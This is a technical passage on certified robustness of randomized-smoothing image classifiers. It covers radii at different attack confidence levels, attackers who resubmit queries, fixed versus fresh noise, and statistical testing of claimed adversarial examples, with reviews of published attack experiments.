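A classifier that abstains when the vote is close has two level-P_a radii, one for an attacker who wants a wrong label and one for an attacker who will settle for an abstention. Both follow from the slope bound with the appropriate value of q.

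Under the rule of Cohen and colleagues with 100 votes and α = 0.001, forcing a wrong label at level 0.8 requires q of about 0.703. The added distance is σ Φ⁻¹(0.703), or about 0.53σ, which is five times the distance added without refusals. It raises the radius in the example from 0.347 to 0.454.

If a refusal also counts as success, q of about 0.376 is enough. Because Φ⁻¹(0.376) is negative, the radius is 0.32σ shorter than R, which makes it about 0.24 in the example. Between 0.24 and 0.32, the ordinary certificate still guarantees the ideal classifier's label, but an attacker may be able to make the deployed classifier refuse or return another label on 80% of runs. This quantifies the warning by Cohen and colleagues that attackers can force refusals inside the certified radius.

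The two radii move closer together as the number of votes increases. With 10,000 votes, the radius is 0.333 for a wrong label and 0.313 for either a wrong label or a refusal.

### The general form with a threshold

All of these radii depend on how far the share of "owl" votes has to fall before the attacker succeeds. If τ is the share that "owl" must keep, the attacker has to move at least

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

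*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for images before extending it to systems that take both text and images as input. Setting τ to one half gives the ordinary certificate, and 1 − q* gives the level-P_a radius. The paper uses a much smaller τ for safety filters.

The certified radius grows with the attacker's required level but shrinks when the defender demands a higher retained vote share, because these demands move τ in opposite directions. An attacker who requires a higher level needs more wrong votes, so it takes a larger perturbation to push the vote share of "owl" low enough. If the defender wants "owl" to keep 60% of the votes instead of 50%, a smaller perturbation can push it below the required share.

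The table shows this for the example with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9. The rows that mention refusals assume 100 votes and α = 0.001.

| Share τ | Radius | Guarantee for every shorter change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.531 | One vote is wrong with probability below 0.8 |
| 0.297 | 0.454 | With refusals, the answer is "hawk" on fewer than 80% of runs |
| 0.458 | 0.347 | A majority of 101 votes is wrong with probability below 0.8 |
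| 0.500 | 0.320 | The ideal classifier returns "owl" |
| 0.624 | 0.241 | With refusals, the answer is "owl" on more than 20% of runs |
| 0.770 | 0.136 | With refusals, the answer is "owl" on about 99% of runs or more |

A larger radius in this table comes with a weaker guarantee rather than a better defence. Inside the level-0.8 radius, attacks can still succeed almost 80% of the time. The radius is larger for a single vote (0.531) than for 101 votes (0.347), but a classifier that takes one vote is wrong on 10% of runs even on the unaltered photograph, where one that takes 101 votes is almost never wrong. A radius is therefore only meaningful together with its level and number of votes, or with its threshold.

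The last row is an example of the stricter certificate that Cohen and colleagues suggest to prevent forced refusals. In this example, keeping refusals below about 1% reduces the certified distance by more than half.

The same form works when the average network score replaces the vote probability. Kumar and colleagues use the slope bound to find the lowest average score that an altered input can have at a given distance. The defender can choose any threshold for this score.

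### When votes provide only a lower bound on p_A

In practice, a certificate uses a lower bound on p_A, and the bound exceeds the true value with probability at most α. The radius rises with p_A, so an underestimate only makes the radius smaller than necessary. The term σ Φ⁻¹(q*) needs no estimate, because the defender knows σ and n and can calculate q* for any level.

The guarantee then involves two separate draws of noise. The first draw produces the certificate, which is false with probability at most α. The second takes place each time someone submits the altered photograph. If the certificate is true, every altered input inside the stated radius changes the label with probability below P_a. If it is false, an attacker may be able to do better, in the worst case changing the label every time. Averaged over both draws, the probability of a label change is at most

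P_a + α(1 − P_a).

With P_a = 0.8 and α = 0.001, this is 0.8002. But the average does not protect a defender who relies on one particular certificate, because that certificate is either true or false for as long as the defender uses it.

The votes used for certification and the votes used for each answer affect the radius differently. Suppose 90% of the certification votes agree, α is 0.001, and the deployed classifier answers from 101 votes. The level-0.8 radius is then 0.215 with 100 certification votes, 0.305 with 1,000 and 0.342 with 100,000. It would be 0.347 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. Certifying with 1,000 votes instead of the exact probability reduces the radius by about 0.04, which is more than the 0.026 that requiring level 0.8 adds.

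With two labels, part of the guarantee doesn't need a certificate. The reference label is the more likely one by definition, so p_A is at least one half and R can't be negative. Therefore, no adversarial example of level 0.8 can exist within σ Φ⁻¹(q*) of any original that has a reference label. In the example with 101 votes, that distance is 0.026. With more than two labels, the leading label can have less than half of the votes, so this minimum distance is no longer guaranteed.

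## Attackers who try again, and levels below one half

An attacker with a single try has good reason to require a level above one half, as Maho and colleagues expect. An attacker who can resubmit the same altered image needs only one success, so a much lower level may be enough. An image at that lower level can lie inside the certified radius R.

### One success in N tries

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, by Keane Lucas and colleagues, describes an attacker who resubmits one image until the classifier misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between tries and only needs to see the returned label. The paper calls this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

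Let p be the probability that the label changes on one try. The classifier draws fresh noise for every query, so the tries are independent and all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

To reach an overall chance S, the attacker needs an image of level

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/N).

For the attacker to have a 95% overall chance of success, this level is below one half with five or more tries. It is about 0.26 with 10 tries and 0.03 with 100.

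In the running example with 101 votes, the owl photograph moved by 0.30 gets the label "hawk" on about 26% of runs, although it is still inside the certified radius of 0.32. An attacker who submits it ten times has a 95% chance of getting at least one "hawk".

Repeated tries also affect the earlier comparison of classifiers A and B. A single try against B succeeds 62% of the time on each of five photographs, while A is vulnerable on only three. An attacker who tries ten times will almost certainly succeed against B on all five, but against A still on only three.

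### How far inside the boundary

The level-P_a radius is R + σ Φ⁻¹(q*), and its second term is negative at levels below one half. The table gives this term for an attacker who wants an overall chance of 95%, and the resulting radius in the example with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.32.

| Tries N | Level needed | Added distance, 1 vote | Radius, 1 vote | Added distance, 101 votes | Radius, 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
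| 1 | 0.95 | +1.64σ | 0.732 | +0.205σ | 0.372 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.12σ | 0.289 | −0.015σ | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.65σ | 0.159 | −0.080σ | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.03 | −1.89σ | none | −0.235σ | 0.262 |

With one vote and 100 tries, the formula gives a negative radius, so the attacker doesn't have to change the photograph. One vote on the original is wrong with probability 0.10, so submitting it 100 times is practically certain to produce at least one "hawk".

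With 101 votes, each additional try helps the attacker less, because the required level falls roughly in proportion to 1/N but the distance depends on Φ⁻¹ of that level, which changes slowly. Even a million tries would bring the attacker only about 0.56σ inside R, leaving a radius of 0.18 in the example. Taking more votes is an effective defence against repetition, since with 100,001 votes, 100 tries reduce the radius by less than 0.01σ.

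### A radius for the deployed classifier

Just inside distance R, a single answer from the deployed classifier can be close to a coin toss. A defender may therefore want to promise that the label changes with probability at most δ on any one query. This is the level-P_a radius with P_a = δ. With an odd number of votes, swapping right and wrong votes shows that q* at level δ is one minus q* at level 1 − δ, so the radius is

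R − σ Φ⁻¹(q*), with q* taken at level 1 − δ.

For δ = 0.001 and 101 votes, q* at level 0.999 is 0.650 and the radius is about 0.39σ smaller than R. In the example, the radius falls from 0.320 to 0.224.

| Votes n | Reduction for δ = 0.001 | Radius in the example | Smallest p_A that allows the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09σ | none | 0.999 |
| 101 | 0.385σ | 0.224 | 0.650 |
| 1,001 | 0.122σ | 0.290 | 0.549 |
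| 10,001 | 0.039σ | 0.311 | 0.515 |

The last column matters for originals near the boundary. If "owl" gets 60% of the votes on the original photograph, the ordinary certificate is positive, but a deployed classifier with 101 votes returns the wrong label on more than one run in 1,000 even without an attack. The promise therefore fails at distance zero.

The limit δ applies to each query separately. At δ = 0.001, an attacker with 100 tries can still have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance over all 100 tries at 0.001, the defender has to set δ to about 0.00001, which reduces the radius to R − 0.53σ, or 0.19 in the example. The 0.001 limit then also holds for attackers who change the image between tries, as long as every version stays within the radius.

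The certificate's failure probability α doesn't add up over the tries, because they all depend on the same certificate. With α = 0.001, the possibility of a false certificate raises the attacker's chance of success over the 100 tries from 0.001 to at most about 0.002.

If the classifier follows the rule of Cohen and colleagues and refuses to answer when the vote is close, wrong labels are rare throughout the radius R, so the defender doesn't have to reduce R. With two labels, 100 votes and α = 0.001, an attacker just inside R has about a 4% chance of getting at least one wrong label in 100 tries. The drawback is that nearly all the other tries end in a refusal.

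### Who gets more than one try

Whether attackers can try again depends on the system around the classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a realistic description of an attack must specify, among other things, whether attackers can repeat their attempts and what limits apply to their queries.

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues at the standards agency NIST, limits failed logins to US government services. Most login methods may allow up to 100 failures in a row. Fingerprint and face logins may allow five, or ten if the system also detects fakes such as masks. After that, each new try must wait at least 30 seconds, and the system must switch the method off after 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection. If a system with fake detection used a smoothed classifier with fresh noise,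 an attacker could make ten tries without waiting and the other 90 in about 45 minutes. These are the two cases in the table above, though the guidelines also require a physical device alongside the fingerprint or face.

A content filter may allow many more tries, since an attacker can upload a rejected image again or use another account. One success is often enough, because the image is then public. Some filters in current use vary between runs. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often filters changed their decision when an unaltered input was sent again. Language models acting as filters did so in 4.0–8.6% of cases, the commercial system Jev in 1% or none, and the purpose-built classifier Llama Guard 3 never did.

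However, a service may throttle or suspend an attacker's account if its security filter flags a failed try. For this reason, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count flagged queries separately, and their redesigned attacks produce 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer of them. This risk also limits how low a level the attacker can accept. At level 0.26, an attacker fails about three times on average before the first success, and at level 0.03 about 33 times. If the service closes an account after the first flagged image and new accounts are hard to get, the attacker has only one try and needs a high level.

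Repetition can also favour the defender. Gilmer and colleagues describe an illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past an automated copyright check. If the service checks the stream 100 times during the match, the attacker has to pass every time. To have a 95% chance of doing so, the attacker needs a level of about 0.9995 on each check. With 101 votes, that level is reached 0.41σ outside R, compared with 0.235σ inside it for an attacker who needs one success in 100 tries. The need to pass repeated checks is a better reason for levels far above one half than a general preference for reliable attacks.

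If a system makes one decision and the attacker can't try again, as when a bank checks a scanned document once before granting a loan, none of these adjustments apply. The attacker's chance of success is p, so an attack at a level below one half will probably fail.

### Random and fixed noise compared

If a defender uses the same noise for every query, an attacker can't get a different label by resubmitting the same input. Computers normally calculate "random" numbers deterministically from a starting value called the seed. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) explains that the same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. Resetting the seed to the same value before each prediction therefore produces the same n noise vectors every time.

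Lucas and colleagues compared ordinary smoothing with this fixed-seed version on CIFAR-10 test images, using a base classifier trained on noisy images. They collected 100,000 votes for each image, shuffled them and divided them into groups of n. The majority vote in each group was one prediction of the ordinary smoothed classifier, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per image. From these they estimated p_c, the probability of a correct prediction. The probability that N predictions are all correct is p_c^N, and its average over all images is the accuracy against an attacker with N tries. For the fixed-seed version, they calculated one prediction per image for each n, since it never changes.

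The fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker tried, while ordinary smoothing's accuracy fell with every additional try. Ordinary smoothing did worse at every n tested, including n = 100. The attacker only resubmitted unaltered test images, so the loss came from originals with close votes. The experiment doesn't measure how much repetition helps an attacker who has moved images towards the boundary.

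The paper proves that random noise is never better than fixed noise against repeated tries on average over seeds, but this does not hold for every image. When the owl photograph is moved by 0.30, fixed noise labels it "hawk" for about 26% of seeds. Every try succeeds with one of those seeds and fails with any other, whereas fresh noise would return "owl" on most runs regardless of the seed. After ten tries, the attacker's chance of success is still about 26% with fixed noise, but it would be 95% with fresh noise.

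Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixed noise makes adversarial examples easier to find. They used projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the network's internal calculations to change the image step by step towards a wrong label. Fixed and random smoothing were about equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. They conclude that smoothing's protection comes from combining several votes rather than from unpredictable noise.

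Fixed noise does less well in DiffPure, a different defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Under attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with random noise but only 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds raised accuracy to 83%, and three seeds were enough to match random noise.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* also reports a small advantage for fixed randomness, but in the network's filters instead of the input. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote of 11 networks with fixed random filters kept 67.0% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, compared with 65.9% for a majority vote over 30 runs with fresh filters. However, each of the 11 networks was trained with its own filters, so the advantage may not come from fixing the randomness.

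### What a fixed seed leaves unsolved

Other defences have made the same choice. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which alters the scores a classifier reveals to attackers, rejects a version that randomizes each query because an attacker could resend an input until two different outputs appear. *ADS-C* (2026), a method to stop others from using a classifier's answers to copy it, draws part of its randomness from a fixed seed for each input. The paper accepts that some inputs will therefore always get a wrong label.

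Calculating the noise seed from the image file only stops an attacker from retrying with an exact copy of the image. Changing one pixel by one brightness level produces new noise and gives the attacker another independent try. Using a single seed for all inputs avoids this, but then an image that fools the classifier once will fool it for every user until the defender changes the seed.

Fixed noise also makes the boundary easier to find, because a binary search no longer meets the random answers that mislead it.

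The most serious loss from fixing the noise is the certificate. Lucas and colleagues note that the usual guarantee no longer applies if an attacker knows the noise, because the attacker only has to fool the classifier on those particular noisy copies. In the linear example, the guarantee can fail even if the attacker doesn't know the noise. A fixed seed gives the classifier a sharp boundary, displaced from its correct position by the median of the n noise values in the direction of the attack. For 101 votes, this median has a standard deviation of about 0.125σ. The label changes before the attacker reaches R, which is 0.32, for half of all seeds, and before 0.27 for one seed in twenty.

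A fixed-noise classifier can have a guarantee of its own if it uses enough votes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves that if each vote is wrong with probability at most ½ − η on every image the attacker could submit, a majority of

(100/η²) · log(number of possible images/δ)

fixed votes is right on all of them, except with probability δ over the choice of the noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 levels each, so the logarithm is about 17,000 if the attacker can submit any image. With η = 0.1, the formula gives 170 million votes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, reduces this to about 850,000, which is still far more than any system would use to answer a query.

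*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) avoids random sampling by using a type of noise whose values at different pixels can depend on each other in any way without invalidating the certificate. The system can therefore use a short list of noise patterns and count the votes from all of them exactly. The guarantee covers the L₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, instead of the Euclidean distance. The paper also shows that the same approach fails for ordinary uniform noise added to the image.

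*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) saves time by drawing 100,000 noise samples once and using them to certify every test image. Each certificate still describes the ideal classifier and has its usual failure probability, as long as nobody chose the image knowing the noise.

Fresh noise protects against such an attacker only if it is unpredictable. According to Dahiya and colleagues, someone who knows the internal state of an ordinary random number generator can calculate its next numbers. They also tampered with a generator by changing one bit in every 64, which made certificates overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. NIST's standard randomness tests did not detect the change.

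## Testing whether an attack has reached its level

A single run of the classifier doesn't show how likely the label is to change. To show that an altered input has reached level P_a, a tester has to submit it repeatedly, count the label changes and account for sampling error.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose an attacker submits the altered owl photograph once and the deployed classifier returns "hawk". An input whose label changes on only one run in twenty would produce this result 5% of the time, so one success cannot establish a level above 0.05 at the usual 95% confidence.

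If the label changes with probability p on each run, it changes on all of N runs with probability p^N. For an input below level P_a, this is less than P_a^N. A tester who wants to approve such inputs in at most 5% of tests therefore needs

N ≥ log 0.05 / log P_a

successes in a row. The table also gives the total number of queries for a test that tolerates one failure.

| Level | Successes in a row | Total queries, tolerating one failure |
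|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

An input that has reached the level can still fail these tests. The owl photograph moved by 0.35 changes its label on 84% of runs with 101 votes, so it has reached level 0.8, but it produces 14 successes in a row only about 9% of the time. Because 0.84 is close to 0.8, the tester needs about 660 queries for a 90% chance of confirming the level. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by changing the input slightly more. If the photograph moves by 0.39, its label changes on about 99% of runs, and the photograph passes the 14-query test about 85% of the time.

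When an input is below the level, a test with 95% confidence approves it at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that an approved input has a 95% chance of having reached the level. The tester also needs the correct reference label. If the votes that determined this label could be misleading with probability 0.001, the whole test can go wrong with probability up to 0.051.

### The claim that 1/P_a queries suffice

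Maho and colleagues state that an attacker needs on the order of 1/P_a queries to check an input. For an input of level exactly P_a, 1/P_a is the average number of queries until the first success. It falls as the level rises, from 1.25 at level 0.8 to 1.05 at level 0.95. But the number of successes a tester needs increases with the level. At high levels it is about 3/(1 − P_a), which is 60 at level 0.95 and 300 at level 0.99.

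No fixed number of queries is enough for all levels close to 1, so the claim is wrong even if "of order" is read generously, as allowing any constant factor. For example, 14 successes in a row can't establish level 0.99, since an input of level 0.9 produces them 23% of the time.

The formula gives the number of queries needed to rule out a level. An input of level P_a fails N times in a row with probability at most (1 − P_a)^N. Two failures in a row therefore reject level 0.8 with 95% confidence, while rejecting level 0.03 takes 99, or about 3/P_a. This matters mainly to attackers who plan many attempts and can accept a low level.

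### When the tester can see single votes

The majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. A tester who can see the individual votes can check whether the wrong-vote probability q is at least q*. For 101 votes and level 0.8, q* is 0.542. Five wrong votes in a row are enough evidence that q is at least this high, because an input with q below q* produces them less than 5% of the time.

| Level | Answers in a row | Votes behind those answers | Wrong votes in a row, if visible |
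|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 1,414 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 5,959 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 302,495 | 7 |

The saving is this large only for inputs that are far past the boundary, where nearly every vote is wrong. When q is only slightly above q*, visible votes reduce the number of votes needed by a factor of about

P_a(1 − P_a)/φ(z)²,

where z is Φ⁻¹(P_a) and φ is the height of the bell curve. This factor is about 2 at level 0.8, 4.5 at level 0.95 and 88 at level 0.999. For the owl photograph with q = 0.55, a 90% chance of confirming level 0.8 takes about 31,000 visible votes, compared with about 67,000 votes hidden behind 660 answers.

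One deployed answer can be enough to test whether an attack has reached its level, if the vote count is visible. For example, 64 wrong votes out of 101 support level 0.8 with 95% confidence. With more than two labels, a safe version of the test counts only votes for one wrong label, chosen before the votes come in.

Defenders and researchers can usually see these votes, but an attacker who receives only the label can't. The difference in computing time is considerable for large models. Park and colleagues' estimate for certifying ImageNet implies at most about 930 votes per second. At that speed, testing a single altered image takes about 1.5 seconds with 14 answers and more than five minutes with 2,995. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the 10,000 to 100,000 samples usually considered necessary for a certificate are already infeasible for models that process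 both images and text.

### Why long searches find false successes

An attack normally tries many altered inputs and keeps the best one. Suppose that, of 1,000 altered images, ten change the label on 95% of runs and the other 990 on 75% of runs. The tester requires level 0.8 and approves any image that changes the label on 14 runs in a row. On average, about five of the first ten pass, and so do about 18 of the other 990. Most of the approved images fall short of the level, even though the test has 95% confidence for each image.

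A stricter test can keep the chance of even one false approval below 5%. For 1,000 images, it must require 45 successes in a row, and only about one of the ten good images then passes. It is usually better to use the first test only to select images, then retest those with fresh queries. After another 14 queries each, about 2.4 good images and 0.3 others remain. Cohen and colleagues use fresh votes for the same reason when they certify an input.

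Attacks that minimize the change are especially prone to this error, because they select inputs near the original, where successes are more often due to chance. With 101 votes, the classifier changes its label for the owl photograph moved by 0.30 on 26% of runs. An attack that tries ten photographs at this distance and stops at the first success will succeed 95% of the time. It then reports a change of 0.30, although no adversarial example of level 0.8 exists within 0.347 of the original.

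This problem may explain a reported break of smoothing certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied attacks that exploit rounding in computer arithmetic. Rounding can make a calculated certified radius slightly too large, so an adversarial example can exist just inside it. On random linear classifiers, which have exact certificates and give the same answer every time, their attack succeeded in about 50% of cases. This fell to about 5% when they also ruled out rounding errors in the measured distance. Against smoothed classifiers of handwritten digits, they report success rates of up to 21%, although the certificates had a failure probability of 0.1%.

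In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce the result for smoothing and suggest two reasons it might be luck. The attack appears to have relied on a plain majority vote at the altered input, without checking whether the wrong label's lead was larger than chance could explain. It also tried many candidates, so the wrong label was likely to win one of the votes by chance.

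This can easily happen in the running example. If 90% of 100,000 votes go to "owl", the certified radius is about 0.316, while the true distance to the flat boundary is 0.320. At a distance of 0.316, the ideal classifier still returns "owl", but a deployed classifier with 101 votes returns "hawk" on about 45% of runs. Neither explanation applies to the linear classifiers that Jin and colleagues attacked, because those classifiers don't use sampling.

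Rounding can nevertheless break a smoothing certificate. Voráček and Hein construct a classifier whose input is a single number. At one point its certified radius is 1.26, but its smoothed label is different at a second point only 0.82 away. The certified label received 46% of 100,000 votes at the second point, about 25 standard errors below one half, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On ordinary trained networks, the certificates they corrected for rounding were almost identical to the standard ones. Rounding alone is therefore a less likely explanation for a success rate of 21%, though still a possible one.

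### Tests that can stop early

If a tester plans 14 queries but continues after a failure until 14 successes in a row appear, almost any input will eventually produce them. An input whose label changes on 70% of runs takes about 490 queries on average to do so.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, by Voráček, describes the same problem for certificates. A standard certificate uses its whole failure probability on one sample of fixed size, so the defender can't add votes if 100,000 turn out to be too few, and wastes 99,990 of them if ten would have been enough. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval for the unknown probability after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the tester can check the results after any vote and decide whether to stop.

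One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a bettor who starts with one coin and bets on every result. The odds are fair if the label changes with probability 0.8, so a winning one-coin bet returns 1.25 coins on "change" and 5 coins on "no change". If the true probability is 0.8, the bettor's expected wealth stays at one coin, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore approve the input as soon as the bettor has 20 coins.

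A bettor who stakes everything on "change" reaches 20 coins after 14 successes but loses everything at the first failure, so this strategy is the same as the test that requires 14 successes in a row. A more cautious bettor stakes 90% on "change" and 10% on "no change", so a success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. This bettor needs 26 successes to reach 20 coins if there are no failures, and each failure adds about six to that number. If the label actually changes on 90% of runs, the cautious bettor needs a little over 80 queries on average. With both strategies, a false approval is less likely when the true probability is below 0.8 than when it is exactly 0.8.

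The paper's own betting strategy sets the stakes based on earlier results. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether a smoothed classifier was certifiably robust at distance 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that checks only at a few fixed sample sizes. At distance 2, it needed 2,130 votes, compared with 4,623 for the earlier method.

These experiments tested certificates for original images, but deciding whether q is above q* at an attacked image is mathematically the same task, since both require deciding whether an unknown vote probability is above a known threshold. Stopping early saves the most votes when that probability is far from the threshold, while an input very close to it may still need an enormous number of votes. Early stopping also doesn't solve the problem of long searches, because its guarantee covers a single input, not whichever of a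 thousand inputs got the luckiest votes.

### The 2022 experiments

Maho and colleagues tested their definition on 200 random ImageNet photographs. Their main base classifier was ResNet50, a standard image network. Smoothing it with σ = 0.05 reduced accuracy by 3%, and smoothing it with σ = 0.15 reduced accuracy by 12%. They also smoothed a version trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25, which again lost about 12%. They compared these systems with a network trained on attacked images.

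The researchers used three attacks that rely only on the returned label: HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS. All three normally achieve good results within 1,000 queries, and they allowed each up to 2,000. They measured the average length of the change each attack needed.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How do attack distances compare with certified radii? | Attacks needed changes at least 30 times as long |
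| Does a higher required level protect the classifier? | Only slightly |
| Does more noise protect it? | A larger σ reduced accuracy without making attacks harder |
| Does training on noise help? | Robustness and accuracy were the same as for the ordinary network with σ = 0.15 |
| Do more votes protect it? | No, all three attacks did worse against fewer votes |

Noise training did even worse against RayS, where the noise-trained network was less robust than the ordinary network without smoothing. The noise-trained network nevertheless had larger certified radii, so a ranking by certified radius can be a poor guide to how well systems resist a particular attack.

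To save computing time, the researchers only required a share P_a of each altered image's n votes to be wrong, rather than checking each image with repeated queries. If an attack tried 2,000 images and each needed 14 answers of 101 votes, the repeated queries alone could take about 50 minutes per original photograph at the speed estimated above.

The table compares the shortcut with the definition at level 0.8.

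| Votes n | Wrong votes that the shortcut requires | Chance that an input exactly at level 0.8 passes | Level of an input with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 81 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

The shortcut requires 81 of the 101 votes to be wrong, more than the 64 that a proper statistical test would require.

The shortcut can also be too lenient when there are very few votes, because it relies on a single draw. With three votes, an input with q = 0.6 reaches only level 0.65 but passes 22% of the time, so a search that tries many such inputs will probably find one that passes.

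This criticism does not undermine the finding that a higher confidence level adds little distance when n is large, because the actual definition is less strict. But the lucky passes make the result harder to interpret when n is small.

The shortcut also relies on the vote count, which a label-only attacker wouldn't see. If such an attacker had to confirm level 0.8 with 14 queries for each candidate, a budget of 2,000 queries would cover only 142 complete checks. The experiment therefore underestimates how many queries a real attacker would need to be confident of success.

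### Upper and lower bounds on the nearest example

An attack can give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the attack finds an altered input at distance 6 that really has the required level, and the level-P_a radius is 0.2, the nearest example is between 0.2 and 6 away. The ratio of 30 between these bounds doesn't show where in that range the true distance lies, so it doesn't measure how weak the attack is or how conservative the certificate is.

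If the networks were at all robust, part of the gap in the 2022 experiments must come from the certificates. With σ = 0.05 and the usual α of 0.001, the certified radius is only about 0.19 even when all 100,000 votes agree. If the nearest adversarial example were at distance 5.7, even a perfect attack would find it at 30 times the certified radius.

An example from Maho and colleagues also suggests that the true distance can be much larger than the certified radius. For one photograph, they used an attack with full access to ResNet50 to find a close adversarial example for the unsmoothed network. They then had to move a further distance of 4.0 in the same direction before half of the noisy votes were wrong. That distance is more than four times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify even at σ = 0.25. There may be a shorter path in another direction, however, because the attack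 searched for the boundary of the unsmoothed network.

In 2026, Li attacked smoothed language models that detect malicious network traffic. In every test, the models resisted attacks more often than their certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Li concludes that certificates from 200 votes are conservative, but the attacks may have been weak because they were designed on a different model and then transferred. The two rates also have different denominators, because the attack tests included only inputs the system had classified correctly. As Li acknowledges, the attack limit applied to the largest change in any single feature while the certificate used Euclidean distance, so the comparison is only a consistency check.

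### Adversarial examples that can be certified

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call an adversarial example "confident" if the ideal classifier labels it differently from the original and the altered input can itself be certified with a positive radius. In practice, a lower bound on the probability of the wrong label must exceed an upper bound on the probability of every other label, with α = 0.005 for these bounds. This condition excludes inputs for which the wrong label wins a majority of the samples only by chance. One reason for the condition is that an input exactly on the boundary has a certified radius of zero, which a careful defender would probably notice.

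A confident example doesn't necessarily reach level 0.8. With two labels, the condition establishes only that q is above one half, so the deployed classifier gives the wrong label more often than not. The more votes the test uses, the smaller the majority of wrong votes needed to meet the condition. With 101 votes and a one-sided test at 0.005, the attacker needs 64 wrong votes, which by coincidence is also enough to support level 0.8 with 95% confidence. With 100,000 votes, a wrong share of about 50.4% is enough to meet the condition. If the deployed classifier uses 101 votes, an input with q = 0.504 gets the wrong label on only about 53% of runs.

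The bound of 0.005 also covers only one test. If a search independently tested 100 inputs exactly on the boundary, it would find at least one false "confident" example about 39% of the time. As with any other search, fresh votes on the final input would solve this problem.

The researchers tested smoothed ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attack uses the defender's certificates to guide the search, and they assume the attacker has extensive knowledge of the classifier. The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). "Excess" is how much the size of the change exceeded the original input's certified radius, counting only successful attacks.

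| Dataset and σ | Success, new attack | Median change, new attack | Excess, new attack | Success, PGD | Excess, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 90% | 99% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 82% | 211% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 91% | 188% |

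These changes are about 1.6 to 2.6 times the certified radius, far below the factor of 30 in the 2022 experiments. The attackers here knew much more about the classifier, which suggests that the earlier label-only attacks caused a good part of the gap. But the networks and noise levels also differed, and a larger σ allows larger certificates, so some of the drop in the ratio may not be due to the attacks.

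Leaving out failures makes the ImageNet figures look better than they should. The new attack failed on 37% of images at σ = 0.5 and 48% at σ = 1.0, and these images probably needed larger changes. PGD succeeded on more images, so its larger excess may partly reflect harder cases. The new attack's advantage is more convincing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates were similar.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep both certificates and label probabilities confidential. A tester can also use these figures to tell how far past the boundary an altered input is. An attacker who receives only labels has to make repeated queries to get that information.

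### Noise and sample counts

The finding that fewer votes make a classifier more robust depends on the attack. HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS all use binary search and rely on consistent answers. PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for random classifiers, instead estimates how noisy the answers are and adjusts its number of queries. The table gives the median size of the change each attack needed on handwritten digits.

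| Randomly changed answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

PopSkipJump was unaffected by the noise. In further tests on digits and CIFAR-10, it did about as well against several randomized defences, including Gaussian input noise, as HopSkipJump did against the same networks undefended. The researchers conclude that these defences offered almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. However, PopSkipJump could need as many as a million queries when the noise was strong. Using a small number of votes may therefore still protect a system that strictly limits queries, but the experiments of Maho and colleagues do not show that it would stop an attack designed for random answers.

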